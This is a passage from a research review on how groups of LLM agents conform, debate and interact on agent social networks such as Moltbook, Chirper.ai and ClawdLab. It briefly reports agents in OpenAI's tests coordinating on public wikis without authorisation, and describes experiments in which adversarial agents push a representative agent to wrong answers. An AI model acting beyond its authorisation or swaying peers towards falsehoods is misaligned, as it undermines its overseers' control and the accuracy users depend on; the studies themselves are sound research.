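Agents choosing between "k" and "z" have nothing to give up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran almost the same experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "gun control" and "gun rights". They added one term to the formula:

P = ½{1 + tanh[b(m + h)]}

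The new term, h, is the agent's own leaning, measured in the same units as the lead. When the group is evenly split, an agent with h = 0.2 behaves like a neutral agent that sees a 60–40 split in favour of the first agent's preferred option.

In a group with b = 2 and h = 0.2, each agent would choose its preferred option 69% of the time if the others were evenly divided. From an even start, the group moves to that option. But if more than about 72% of the agents start on the other option, the formula predicts that the group will move further towards it and stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting the option they don't prefer. If h is 0.3, the group moves to the preferred option from any start. At b = 2, the group can stay on the other option only if h is below about 0.27, and this threshold rises with b.

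Experiments with 50 agents were consistent with this. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly divided groups always settled on the first. When 70% of agents started on the second, some groups settled on the first and others on the second. When 90% did, almost all groups settled on the second. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model settled on renewable energy whatever the starting split. The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck on the option it leans against for more than 60% of option pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

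Dolan writes that groups often fell into these states because early interactions had created a false majority. In the experiments, though, the researchers created the majority, either by choosing the starting opinions or by adding agents that never changed theirs. When agents clearly prefer one option, a group that starts evenly divided should rarely settle on the other.

"Misalignment" is also a strong word for some of these outcomes. It means only that the group supports the opposite of what its members lean towards, and many of the opinion pairs concern political questions on which reasonable people disagree. De Marzo's team inferred those leanings from how agents responded to lists of their peers' opinions, rather than by asking agents with no list. The agents had to reply with only an opinion, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and they didn't see what they had supported before. A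 list in which 45 of 49 lines name the same opinion also resembles the repeated text that swayed Hu and Qu's small models even without a speaker. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but could move a pair of opinions across the dividing line.

### Can the shift be undone?

In another experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The 50 adopted that position and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, it took 225 stubborn agents to move a group of 50, and the group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents left.

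Whether the shift lasts depends on the same dividing line. If the agents' leaning is strong enough compared with the pull of the majority, removing the cause reverses the shift. Otherwise the group has to be pushed back past a tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues did this by gradually replacing the stubborn agents with ones that supported the other opinion. The group kept its opinion for a while, then switched abruptly. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. They say that fewer than 10% stubborn agents can be enough to tip a group for some pairs of opinions, though in the example above they made up 41% of the enlarged group.

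This set-up should have an easier remedy. The agents remember nothing, so the unwanted majority exists only in the list that the program shows them. If the program asked every agent once without the list, most should return to their own leaning, and the list would then show the preferred option in the lead. This would be harder where agents keep memories or have already written the majority's opinion into shared documents, because they would reintroduce it themselves.

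### From arbitrary choices to right answers

Agreement is often useful when the choice is arbitrary. If several agents write parts of one program, it hardly matters which date format they use as long as they all use the same one. But on a factual question, agreeing with the others doesn't help if they are wrong.

The dynamics nevertheless look similar. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) describes groups of agents answering questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Groups that started mostly right settled on the right answer, while those that started mostly wrong settled confidently on a wrong one. When a minority was right, the majority overruled it in 71% to 100% of cases. Neither increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents nor showing each agent's confidence made a difference. A group of different models scored 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for its best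 member.

If a group moves to whichever answer had the most support at the start, its discussion is no more accurate than a vote taken beforehand, and the final verdict doesn't show how close that vote was. If five agents each start with an independent 70% chance of being right, every verdict after such a discussion would be unanimous, and 16.3% of them would be wrong. If the same agents voted without any discussion, about 1.4% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

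On factual questions, what the model knows plays the role of the leaning h. On an easy question the model leans strongly towards the right answer, so a group should recover from a bad start, as it did with renewable energy. On a hard question the leaning is weak and the starting majority decides the group's answer, which fits the tendency of single models to conform more on hard questions. A model with a misconception leans towards the wrong answer, and if that leaning is strong enough, a group of its copies would return to the wrong answer even after someone had corrected most of them.

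A group's starting opinions may matter less when its members exchange written messages. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through several rounds of discussion and found that the final opinion depended mainly on the subject and the models' built-in biases, and very little on the agents' initial opinions. A model may rely more on its own view when it writes out an argument than when it reads a list of one-word votes. It would be hard for a false majority to sway such a group, but also hard to correct a fault that all its members share.

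## How do agents behave on social networks of their own?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what each agent saw and what question it answered. On a social network for agents, thousands of people set up agents with different instructions, and the agents read whatever the others post. This is closer to how agents will interact in practice, but it makes it much harder to determine why an agent behaved as it did, or whether the agent or its owner was behind a given post.

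### How an agent uses Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, where people may only read. It works like Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities called submolts, replying to posts and comments, and voting them up or down. Votes count toward an agent's running score, called karma, and can move a post up or down the feed.

Agents connect to Moltbook through OpenClaw, a free program that Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. OpenClaw runs an agent on its owner's computer and can save memories between sessions. The owner picks the LLM and writes a description of the agent's personality.

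According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), once the owner adds Moltbook, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals, known as the heartbeat, and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops. The interval was a few hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. Because all the agents download the same checklist, Moltbook's operators can change how they all behave by editing that one file.

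Zerhoudi's team used archived copies of the instructions to compare activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook capped what new agents could do, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. When a new checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%. The researchers conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice.

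Some of the evidence for this is weak. Upvoting had long been recommended, but when it became an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in four days of data. Zerhoudi and colleagues also credit a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community with an 83% fall in such posts. But the share of that community's posts that promoted cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all its other posts also fell by about 79%.

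### Eight months of posts

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. The remaining agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day. The researchers left out the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of all stored comments.

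Much of what remained looked like a human forum. A few posts drew enormous discussions while most drew little attention, although the very largest discussions were somewhat rarer than on Reddit. Conversations also slowed with age, much as they do on Twitter. When a Twitter conversation is ten times as old, its percentage growth rate is about a tenth as high. The fitted figure for Moltbook was about a seventeenth.

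Agents on Moltbook voted differently from people on Reddit. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations for this difference, including hidden disapproval and the author's standing, and ruled them all out. Zerhoudi's team point out that the early checklists prompted agents to comment but not to vote. That could explain why upvotes were scarce, but not why they lagged further behind comments in larger discussions. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of votes on Moltbook, compared with 10–20% on Reddit.

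The similarities are weak evidence that agents socialise as people do. Holtz (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that the same large-scale patterns appear in many networks without social interaction. In mid-2026, agents in OpenAI's tests coordinated on public wikis without authorisation. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the lopsided distribution of attention on those wikis with a model in which agents simply picked from the latest edits. Agents that react to the top of a feed, and never to one another, could produce a similar pattern.

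### Who is posting?

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% of them ever posted or commented. In February, the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X linked to agents' profiles, almost all with only one agent, and concluded that nobody was running a bot farm.

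Both counts could be right. Wiz counted every registration, including unused accounts that scripts had created, while the links to X cover agents that someone later verified. One person can open many X accounts, and about 71% of the linked ones had a default picture and no description, so the number of people behind them could be far below 106,916.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting alone from agents that people were steering. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score just over 1. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores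 above 1).

This probably overstates human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.71 with no human involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Moltbook was also offline for 44 hours in early February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, but had that outage as one of its 20 gaps, would score about 1.45 and count as human-influenced unless the outage was excluded. Zerhoudi's team found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents but took it as a sign of automation, because many of the actions came less than a second apart.

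Li uses the outage to check the method, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li attributes to owners who were actively involved. But regular agents made up an unusually large share, 47.9%, of those active over the next few days. Li's explanation is that they needed no manual help to return, which contradicts the first explanation.

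The posts that made Moltbook famous included claims of consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. Li identified the first agent to post on each of six such themes, and none posted with clearly regular timing. One theme, agents writing about "my human", came from Moltbook's instructions. The timing result is weak evidence because only 15.3% of agents counted as regular, so six agents picked at random would all fall outside that group about 37% of the time.

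Anyone who claims that a religion emerged among agents has to show that no person wrote or ordered the founding post. That is close to impossible on Moltbook, where an unprotected database let people post as any agent. People could not have directed millions of interactions one by one, as De Marzo, Marin and Garcia argue, but a single script can produce a great many. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

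Shared ownership of accounts matters for judging whether agents' votes are independent, as well as whether their behavior is emergent. If one owner runs 88 accounts with the same model and instructions, 88 upvotes from them provide little more information than one.

### Do agents change in response to one another?

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents through Moltbook's first month and reports that they respond strongly to rewards. Agents with the most karma made about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking.

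Chance could explain much of this difference. If upvotes fell at random, an agent with hundreds of posts would, on average, have written about half of its posts after its most popular one. For an agent with three posts, the share would be only a third, because the popular post is part of the total. The low figure may therefore mean only that less popular agents posted less. The 60% could result from the launch, when far more agents were around to vote.

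Feng's team also found that 71% of agents wrote posts that were less like their own profiles after their greatest success. But agents' writing drifted away from their profiles over time anyway, so at least some of this change would have happened without the upvotes.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether scores and commenting influenced what agents wrote. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether its next ten posts became more like the first group and less like the second. The shift was no larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. After an agent commented on a post, its own writing also became no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

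These are better tests of whether agents adapt what they write, but the vote test may not be very sensitive. More than half of the posts in Zerhoudi's data had no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts in a set of ten may often have had nearly the same score. The test also measures something different from what MoltNet measured, because an agent could post more often after a success without making its next posts any more like the successful one.

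The results of Li and colleagues may be compatible with the conformity that laboratory experiments find so easily. Those experiments measure an agent's answer while its peers' answers are still in the prompt. On Moltbook, an agent reads a thread, replies, and stops. OpenClaw can save memories, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. If an agent keeps little of what it reads, its peers could sway it completely within a thread without affecting its next 20 posts. The results are therefore evidence against lasting influence, but much weaker evidence about influence at the moment of reading.

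Influence over a whole community seems equally short-lived. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other agents who were also receiving attention. A handful stood out each day, but which ones did kept changing. When the researchers posted questions asking which agents were influential, the replies did not converge on any names.

### Do they hold conversations?

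Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report that only 13.2% of discussions had no replies to comments. The results differ because De Marzo's team looked at discussions with at least 25 comments, while the typical thread in the other study had two commenters and so little room for an exchange. Even the larger discussions grew mostly through direct replies to the post, and their longest chain was typically three comments.

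Another measure is reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. If agent A has replied to agent B, has B ever replied to A? The estimates vary a lot:

| Study | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | first 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Li | 14 days | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | one month | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 3.3% |

These studies report figures of about 20% to 70% for human networks, but some of the figures count mutual follows, which take less effort than replies.

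Spam probably accounts for part of the drop after the first days. An account that comments once on posts by 10,000 different agents adds 10,000 links, almost none of which will be returned. The four accounts that flooded the site on 5 February did this on a huge scale. But this kind of spam can't be the whole explanation, because Holtz's data end before the flood and 93.5% of comments in them already had no reply. About a third of the messages were also exact duplicates.

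The agents converse little, but that doesn't make them independent. About 62% of them describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, and AI was the most common topic in about 80% of the communities that Zerhoudi's team analysed, including the one for philosophy. This similarity persisted through every change to the instructions, so the researchers attribute it to the language models. Agents this similar can make the same mistakes even when they don't copy one another.

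### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a predecessor of Moltbook, resembles X. People create agents by writing a short description, and the site then runs them on a pool of models, so owners have less opportunity to steer individual posts than they do on Moltbook. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts on the site in the year from May 2023.

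Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents and found that agents resembled the other members of their communities in what they posted. To test for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to be connected, they divided the network of who follows whom into communities and averaged each agent's posts into a list of 384 numbers that represents their meaning. They then compared each agent's similarity to its own community with its similarity to 100 random agents outside it.

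Homophily can arise because agents follow others that already write like them, or because they grow more alike after following them. Only the second is influence. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a single snapshot, so Hashemi and Macy treat influence as a separate question, whose answer depends on how similar the agents were when one began to follow the other. Owners can also make agents similar before the agents read each other's posts, for example when two people each describe an agent that loves astronomy.

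The commenting test by Li and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, which a snapshot lacks, and found no convergence on Moltbook. But it tracked comments rather than follows. An agent that follows another may see its posts repeatedly, which gives influence more chances to build up than a single comment does.

### Networks built for research

Other networks, such as Agent4Science from Chicago and ClawInstitute from Harvard, give agents scientific questions to work on. (Agent4Science is separate from the similarly named Agents4Science conference.) Weidener and colleagues designed two more, ClawdLab and Beach.Science, in response to Moltbook's failings. They object in particular to letting votes decide what deserves attention, because votes on Moltbook had made cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos more prominent.

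ClawdLab organises agents into labs. Each agent has a fixed role, such as the scout, which reviews literature, or the critic, which may do nothing but criticise. A principal investigator, also an agent, runs the lab. A piece of work goes through these steps:

1. An agent completes a task and submits the result.
2. Any member of the lab can file a critique that names specific problems. The lab must resolve it before it can vote.
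3. The principal investigator checks the result with outside tools, such as a protein-folding service or a program that verifies proofs.
4. The principal investigator opens a vote. At least two members, and at least half of the active ones, must vote for or against the result, and a strict majority decides.

Two features of this design should help with independence. The critic can run on a different model from the agent it criticises, which may reduce the faults they share. The tools help more, because other agents' praise for a proof doesn't affect a proof checker's result. But the principal investigator chooses the tools and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious investigator could accept unsupported work. A mistaken one could do the same. Many tasks also have no obvious tool; for example, no program can certify that a literature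 review has represented its sources fairly.

In the worked example, a lab set out to study wrong labels in protein databases. The principal investigator assigned five literature reviews to a scout. A third agent joined later and took less than five minutes to combine two accepted results into a summary and post its conclusions. No critic took part. If the principal investigator and the scout were the only members when the lab accepted those reviews, the scout must have voted on its own work, because acceptance requires at least two votes. The example shows that agents can complete the procedure, but not whether it catches mistakes.

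Beach.Science is more like Moltbook. Any agent can post a hypothesis to a public feed, and others can respond or run their own analysis. Agents earn computing credits instead of karma, for contributions that pass checks for rigour, novelty, reproducibility and usefulness. This should make empty praise less rewarding. It could also favour new findings over careful checks of old ones if novelty gets too much weight.

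### Correction or endorsement?

Measuring whether agents on these research networks correct one another would require counting the critiques they file, how many change a result, and how often the change is right. A rougher measure comes from Moltbook, where Zerhoudi's team used a language model trained on human arguments to classify how each comment related to the message before it. The model labelled 34.2% of comments as support and 0.01% as disagreement, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6%.

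The figure for disagreement looks too low. Feng and colleagues had an LLM judge the comments and found open hostility in 3.6% of them even under posts that were not hostile. Hostility isn't the same as contradicting a claim, but the two often occur together, so the first classifier may be missing the way agents disagree. Even if it missed 99 of every 100 disagreements, support would still be 34 times as common as disagreement.

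Agents sometimes object to how other agents behave. In communities unconnected with cryptocurrency, Feng's team found 886 posts about a wave of automated token trading, of which 305 were complaints. The team calls this enforcing norms, which seems too strong a term given that there were nearly 600,000 trading posts. Manik and Wang, as summarised by Weidener and colleagues, found that posts urging others to act were especially likely to draw replies that upheld the community's norms. Neither finding shows agents checking whether a claim is true.

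Moltbook's written guidance recommended correcting incorrect posts, but the checklist agents followed did not include this step. ClawdLab gives agents in a critic role the power to hold up a vote, so its agents may well disagree more often. But an agent told to find problems may also report ones that don't exist, which would increase the number of critiques without making the results more reliable.

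## How do errors spread through a team of agents, and does debate remove them?

Agents on Moltbook rarely replied to one another, so a mistake in one post had few ways to reach another agent's work. But agents in a team are set up to read each other's output. Whether anyone catches a mistake depends on which agents share what, and with whom, and on what happens when they discuss their answers.

### One wrong figure in three teams

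Suppose again that five agents handle an invoice for 17 items at $24 each, and that the first writes the subtotal as $418 instead of $408.

In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. The second adds tax, the third records the expense, the fourth prepares the payment and the fifth sends it. Any of these four could catch a mistake in the first agent's multiplication by redoing it, but only if it still receives the quantity and price. If each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the mistake, all four miss it 24% of the time. Shared faults make this worse. Suppose no agent can notice half of all mistakes, and each agent has a 60% chance of noticing any other mistake. Each agent's average chance of noticing a mistake is still 30%, but about 51% of mistakes now get through.

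In a *hub*, four agents report to a fifth, which merges their reports. If two of them copy the subtotal from the first agent's notes and the fourth works it out independently, the hub reads $418 three times and $408 once, even though each figure was calculated only once. The hub can catch the mistake by doing the sum itself or by asking where each figure came from, but no other agent checks the hub.

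In an *all-to-all discussion*, every agent reads all the others' answers and may revise its own. The other four agents see the mistake at once, and each may correct it or adopt it. Double counting can build up between rounds. If two agents start with $418 and a third gives in to them, the next round shows three votes for $418, although the third agent did no new calculation.

Boots tested whether a small model gives extra credit to a claim that several publishers repeat. Agents declared an unsupported claim verified 78.3% of the time when it came from several publishers and 75.0% when it came from one, a difference too small to count as an effect. Both groups saw three reports, so the test varied the number of publishers and not the amount of repetition. Three-quarters of agents already accepted the claim from one publisher, which also left little room for an increase. Corrections worked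 better when they named the reports that relied on the bad source. Agents repaired 36 of 63 reports with those corrections, compared with 16 of 63 when the correction didn't name the reports.

### Which shape makes fewer mistakes?

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several shapes, though not a chain. Teams of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. In the star, six agents reported to a hub, which decided in one step. The hierarchy had a middle layer of two agents. In the other teams, agents exchanged judgements with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds. These are the results for GPT-4o at the setting that usually worked best:

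| Team | Accuracy | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 70% | – |
| Hierarchy | 78% | – |
| Star | 82% | – |
| Ring (two neighbours each) | 79% | 5.1 |
| All-to-all (six neighbours each) | 85% | 3.4 |

The other two models also did better when every agent was connected to every other than when the agents were connected in a ring. But groups made more high-confidence mistakes when they had more links or when agents gave more weight to their neighbours' views.

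Part of this comes from the experiment's update rule, which makes agreement faster almost automatically when agents have more links. A program, not the agent, computed each new judgement as an average of the agent's view and its neighbours' views, weighted by stated confidence. At the setting in the table, an agent's own view counted three times as much as one neighbour's. If all agents are equally confident, an agent in a ring can never be outvoted by its two neighbours, but an agent with six neighbours switches when at least five disagree with it.

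The differences in accuracy may also be partly noise. The outer agents in the star answered without seeing anyone else's report, so the weighting should not have affected them. Their accuracy still varied by 12 points as the weighting changed, from 65% to 77%, which is more than the difference between the ring and the all-to-all group.

Han and colleagues also mixed models within a team. A GPT-4o hub with some weaker GPT-3.5 agents was right 82% of the time, compared with 77% for a GPT-3.5 hub with some GPT-4o agents, so good reports did not make up for a weak hub. The GPT-3.5 hub's verdict matched 81% of the reports from its own model and only 69% of those from GPT-4o, which were more accurate. Han's team interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but an unbiased hub would show the same pattern if it made the same mistakes as other GPT-3.5 agents.

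### When one agent decides for the rest

People who use a team of agents often see only the answer of one representative agent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the answers and reasons of five peers, some of them adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer.

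The table shows how often the representative was right on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes. In half of the questions, the accompanying passage contains the answer. In the other half, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

| Representative and question type | 0 adversaries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer in the passage | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
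| o4-mini, answer in the passage | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, nobody can tell | 99.0% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini, nobody can tell | 99.0% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that o4-mini, a reasoning model, is about as easy to sway as the other models, but this holds only when the passage doesn't settle the question. When the passage did settle it, o4-mini resisted five adversaries noticeably better than GPT-4o did.

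A majority vote would have done worse than either model when three of five peers gave the same wrong answer, because the vote would have been wrong every time. GPT-4o was still right on 79% to 88% of these questions. Honest peers improved the representative's accuracy on science and mathematics exam questions, where GPT-4o scored 46.8% alone and 53.8% after receiving responses from five honest copies of itself. The prompt probably exaggerated the damage from adversaries, because it told the representative to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice.

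Three other features of the adversaries mattered:

- *Perceived expertise.* On exam questions with three adversaries, a Qwen2.5 7B representative was right 29.9% of the time when the adversaries ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. No label revealed which model had written what, so the larger model may simply have argued better. GPT-4o adversaries, though more capable still, did less damage (25.2%).
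- *Length.* A single adversary that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence lowered the 7B model's accuracy on BBQ by 3 to 4 percentage points. It lowered the 14B model's by about 10 points when the passage contained the answer, and hardly at all when it didn't.
- *Rhetoric.* Telling three adversaries to stress their credentials, their logic or the reader's emotions did no extra harm to the 7B model. In the 14B model, claims of expertise and a show of logic lowered exam scores, and all three styles cost up to 7 points on BBQ questions with no clear answer.

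The larger model was therefore more sensitive to how its peers argued, at least in this pair. An honest agent that states a correct answer in one line could lose the debate to a wordier agent that is wrong.

### How multi-agent debate works

In a debate, agents can answer each other's arguments before anyone decides. A 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, on improving the factuality and reasoning of language models, introduced the best-known version. The usual procedure is:

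1. Give the question to several agents, often five copies of one model, and have each answer separately.
2. Show every agent the question again, with all the answers from the previous round.
3. Have every agent write a new answer at the same time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
5. Take a majority vote on the last answers.

The discussion and the final vote might each raise accuracy. To separate their effects, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares full debates with a vote taken straight after step 1, on seven benchmarks including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for teams of five.

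| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All-to-all debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All-to-all debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate with fewer links, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a hub, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Debate through a hub did worse than a single agent.

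Qwen's average depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%, while Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the vote and the best debates scored within a third of a point of each other on both benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried. So debate usually added nothing to the vote, and sometimes made accuracy much worse. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones might argue better.

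### Why discussion need not raise accuracy

Choi's team offer a theory of why this happens. In a simple example, an agent starts with ten units of belief, seven on the right answer, $408, and three on $418, and answers at random in those proportions. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one unit of belief for each. Its belief in $408 may rise in any one debate (to 80% if all five answers are right) or fall (to 60% if only two are). But if the other agents have the same beliefs, 3.5 of the five answers will be right on average, so the agent's expected belief in $408 is 10.5 units out of 15, which is still 70%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*.

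The agent also ends up with 15 units of belief instead of 10, as if it had seen more evidence. In later rounds it counts the same agents' new answers, which partly repeat what it has already counted.

The theorem covers only the average agent's accuracy. The group's final vote can become less accurate even when that average stays the same. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Suppose instead that they copy one another, with each answer winning followers in proportion to its support, until all agree. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the group is now right only 70% of the time too, because the agents' answers are no longer independent. If every agent joined the initial majority instead, the group would be as accurate as it was when voting without debate.

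For debate to do better than that, right answers have to win people over more readily than wrong ones do. Let p be the share of agents that are right, v the share of wrong agents that a round corrects, and u the share of right agents that it misleads. Accuracy rises if

(1 − p)v > pu

For an exchange to help when 70% of agents are right, v must be more than 2.3 times u. When 90% are right, v must be more than nine times u, because there are more right answers to lose. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, v was about 2.1 times u when the peers were evenly split. At that ratio, an exchange would help agents that are right less than about 68% of the time and harm those that are right more often.

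To see how much accuracy could improve, Choi's team used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. Nobody has the key in practice, so the team also tried rules that pulled agents towards the previous round's majority. These rules raised accuracy in two-round debates from about 73% to 76%, still just short of the vote.

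An agent that changes its answer in a debate might have done so just by reconsidering alone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, therefore compared agents that reconsidered alone, agents that saw only their peers' answers, and agents that also saw the reasoning. They point out that neither changed answers nor growing agreement shows that peers improved the answer.

### DeGroot's model of opinion averaging

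Many debates concern matters of degree, such as how strongly to support a proposal. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described groups whose members repeatedly average their opinions:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) lists each agent's opinion after t rounds. Each row of W gives the weights one agent puts on all the agents' opinions, including its own, and sums to 1.

In an example with three agents, each agent's opinion is the probability it gives to a subtotal of $408. Agent A starts at 0, certain that the subtotal is $418, while B and C start at 1. A puts 90% of its weight on its own opinion and 5% on each of the others. B and C each put 40% on A's opinion, 30% on B's and 30% on C's.

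| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Long run | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In round 1, for example, B's new opinion is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The long-run opinion is an average of the starting ones, with a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for each of the others, so the group ends up 80% sure of the wrong figure even though two of the three agents started out right. A's large weight is partly due to double counting. By round 2, B and C have moved towards A only because they listened to it, but A takes their lower opinions as further support for its own.

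The model also predicts how fast a group agrees. In this example, the gap between A and the others halves every round. In general, the speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which is 0.5 here. The closer it is to 1, the longer disagreement lasts. It is usually smaller in networks with more links.

### Right speed, wrong destination

Yazici and colleagues tested both predictions on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents started out in favour of, neutral on or against subjects such as bitcoin and veganism, and exchanged written messages with their neighbours for 80 rounds. Their prompts specified how much weight to give their own previous opinion. Another model then scored each message on a scale from strongly against to strongly for.

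Disagreement shrank about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts from the network, but the model failed to predict where the group would end up. It correctly predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards favouring it.

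A small change to the equation shows how both results can hold. If each agent averages as before but also moves 5% of the way towards an opinion that the LLM favours on that subject, differences between agents shrink only slightly faster than without this pull. But each round also removes 5% of what remains of the starting opinions, so less than 2% is left after 80 rounds. The agents then converge on the opinion the model favours, at a speed set by the network.

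*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. Its equations needed a bias term to predict the agents' opinions accurately. In tests with 60 agents, an equation that used only the bias and each agent's own earlier opinions had a mean error of 0.0357, almost as accurate as the best equation that included social influence, which had a mean error of 0.0351. Agents that converge may therefore have influenced each other very little. Yazici's results make that unlikely as a general rule, because the speed of agreement would not depend so closely on the network if agents ignored their neighbours.

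By contrast, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that DeGroot's model describes LLM discussions well. That study fitted the model to completed conversations, which is an easier test than predicting the outcome from known weights. It also used a neutral topic, on which the LLMs should have had less bias.

### A drift towards agreement

Some models lean towards agreeing with whatever statement they are discussing. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents discussed whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). An agent heard a randomly chosen neighbour's argument, then moved its opinion one step towards the neighbour's if it accepted the argument and one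 step away if it rejected it.

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started evenly divided moved to the agreeing side, typically within 20 to 40 rounds. They stayed divided only when agents were linked almost exclusively to others on their own side. A large disagreeing majority could also persist, because its members rarely interacted with agents on the agreeing side.

The first version of the study ran each setting only once. In a later version with ten runs per setting, Cau and colleagues found the same drift in Llama 3.2 3B, but Gemma 3 4B barely moved from its starting split, whatever the network. It began to shift only when the prompt also described how opinions were distributed among an agent's neighbours. The drift therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

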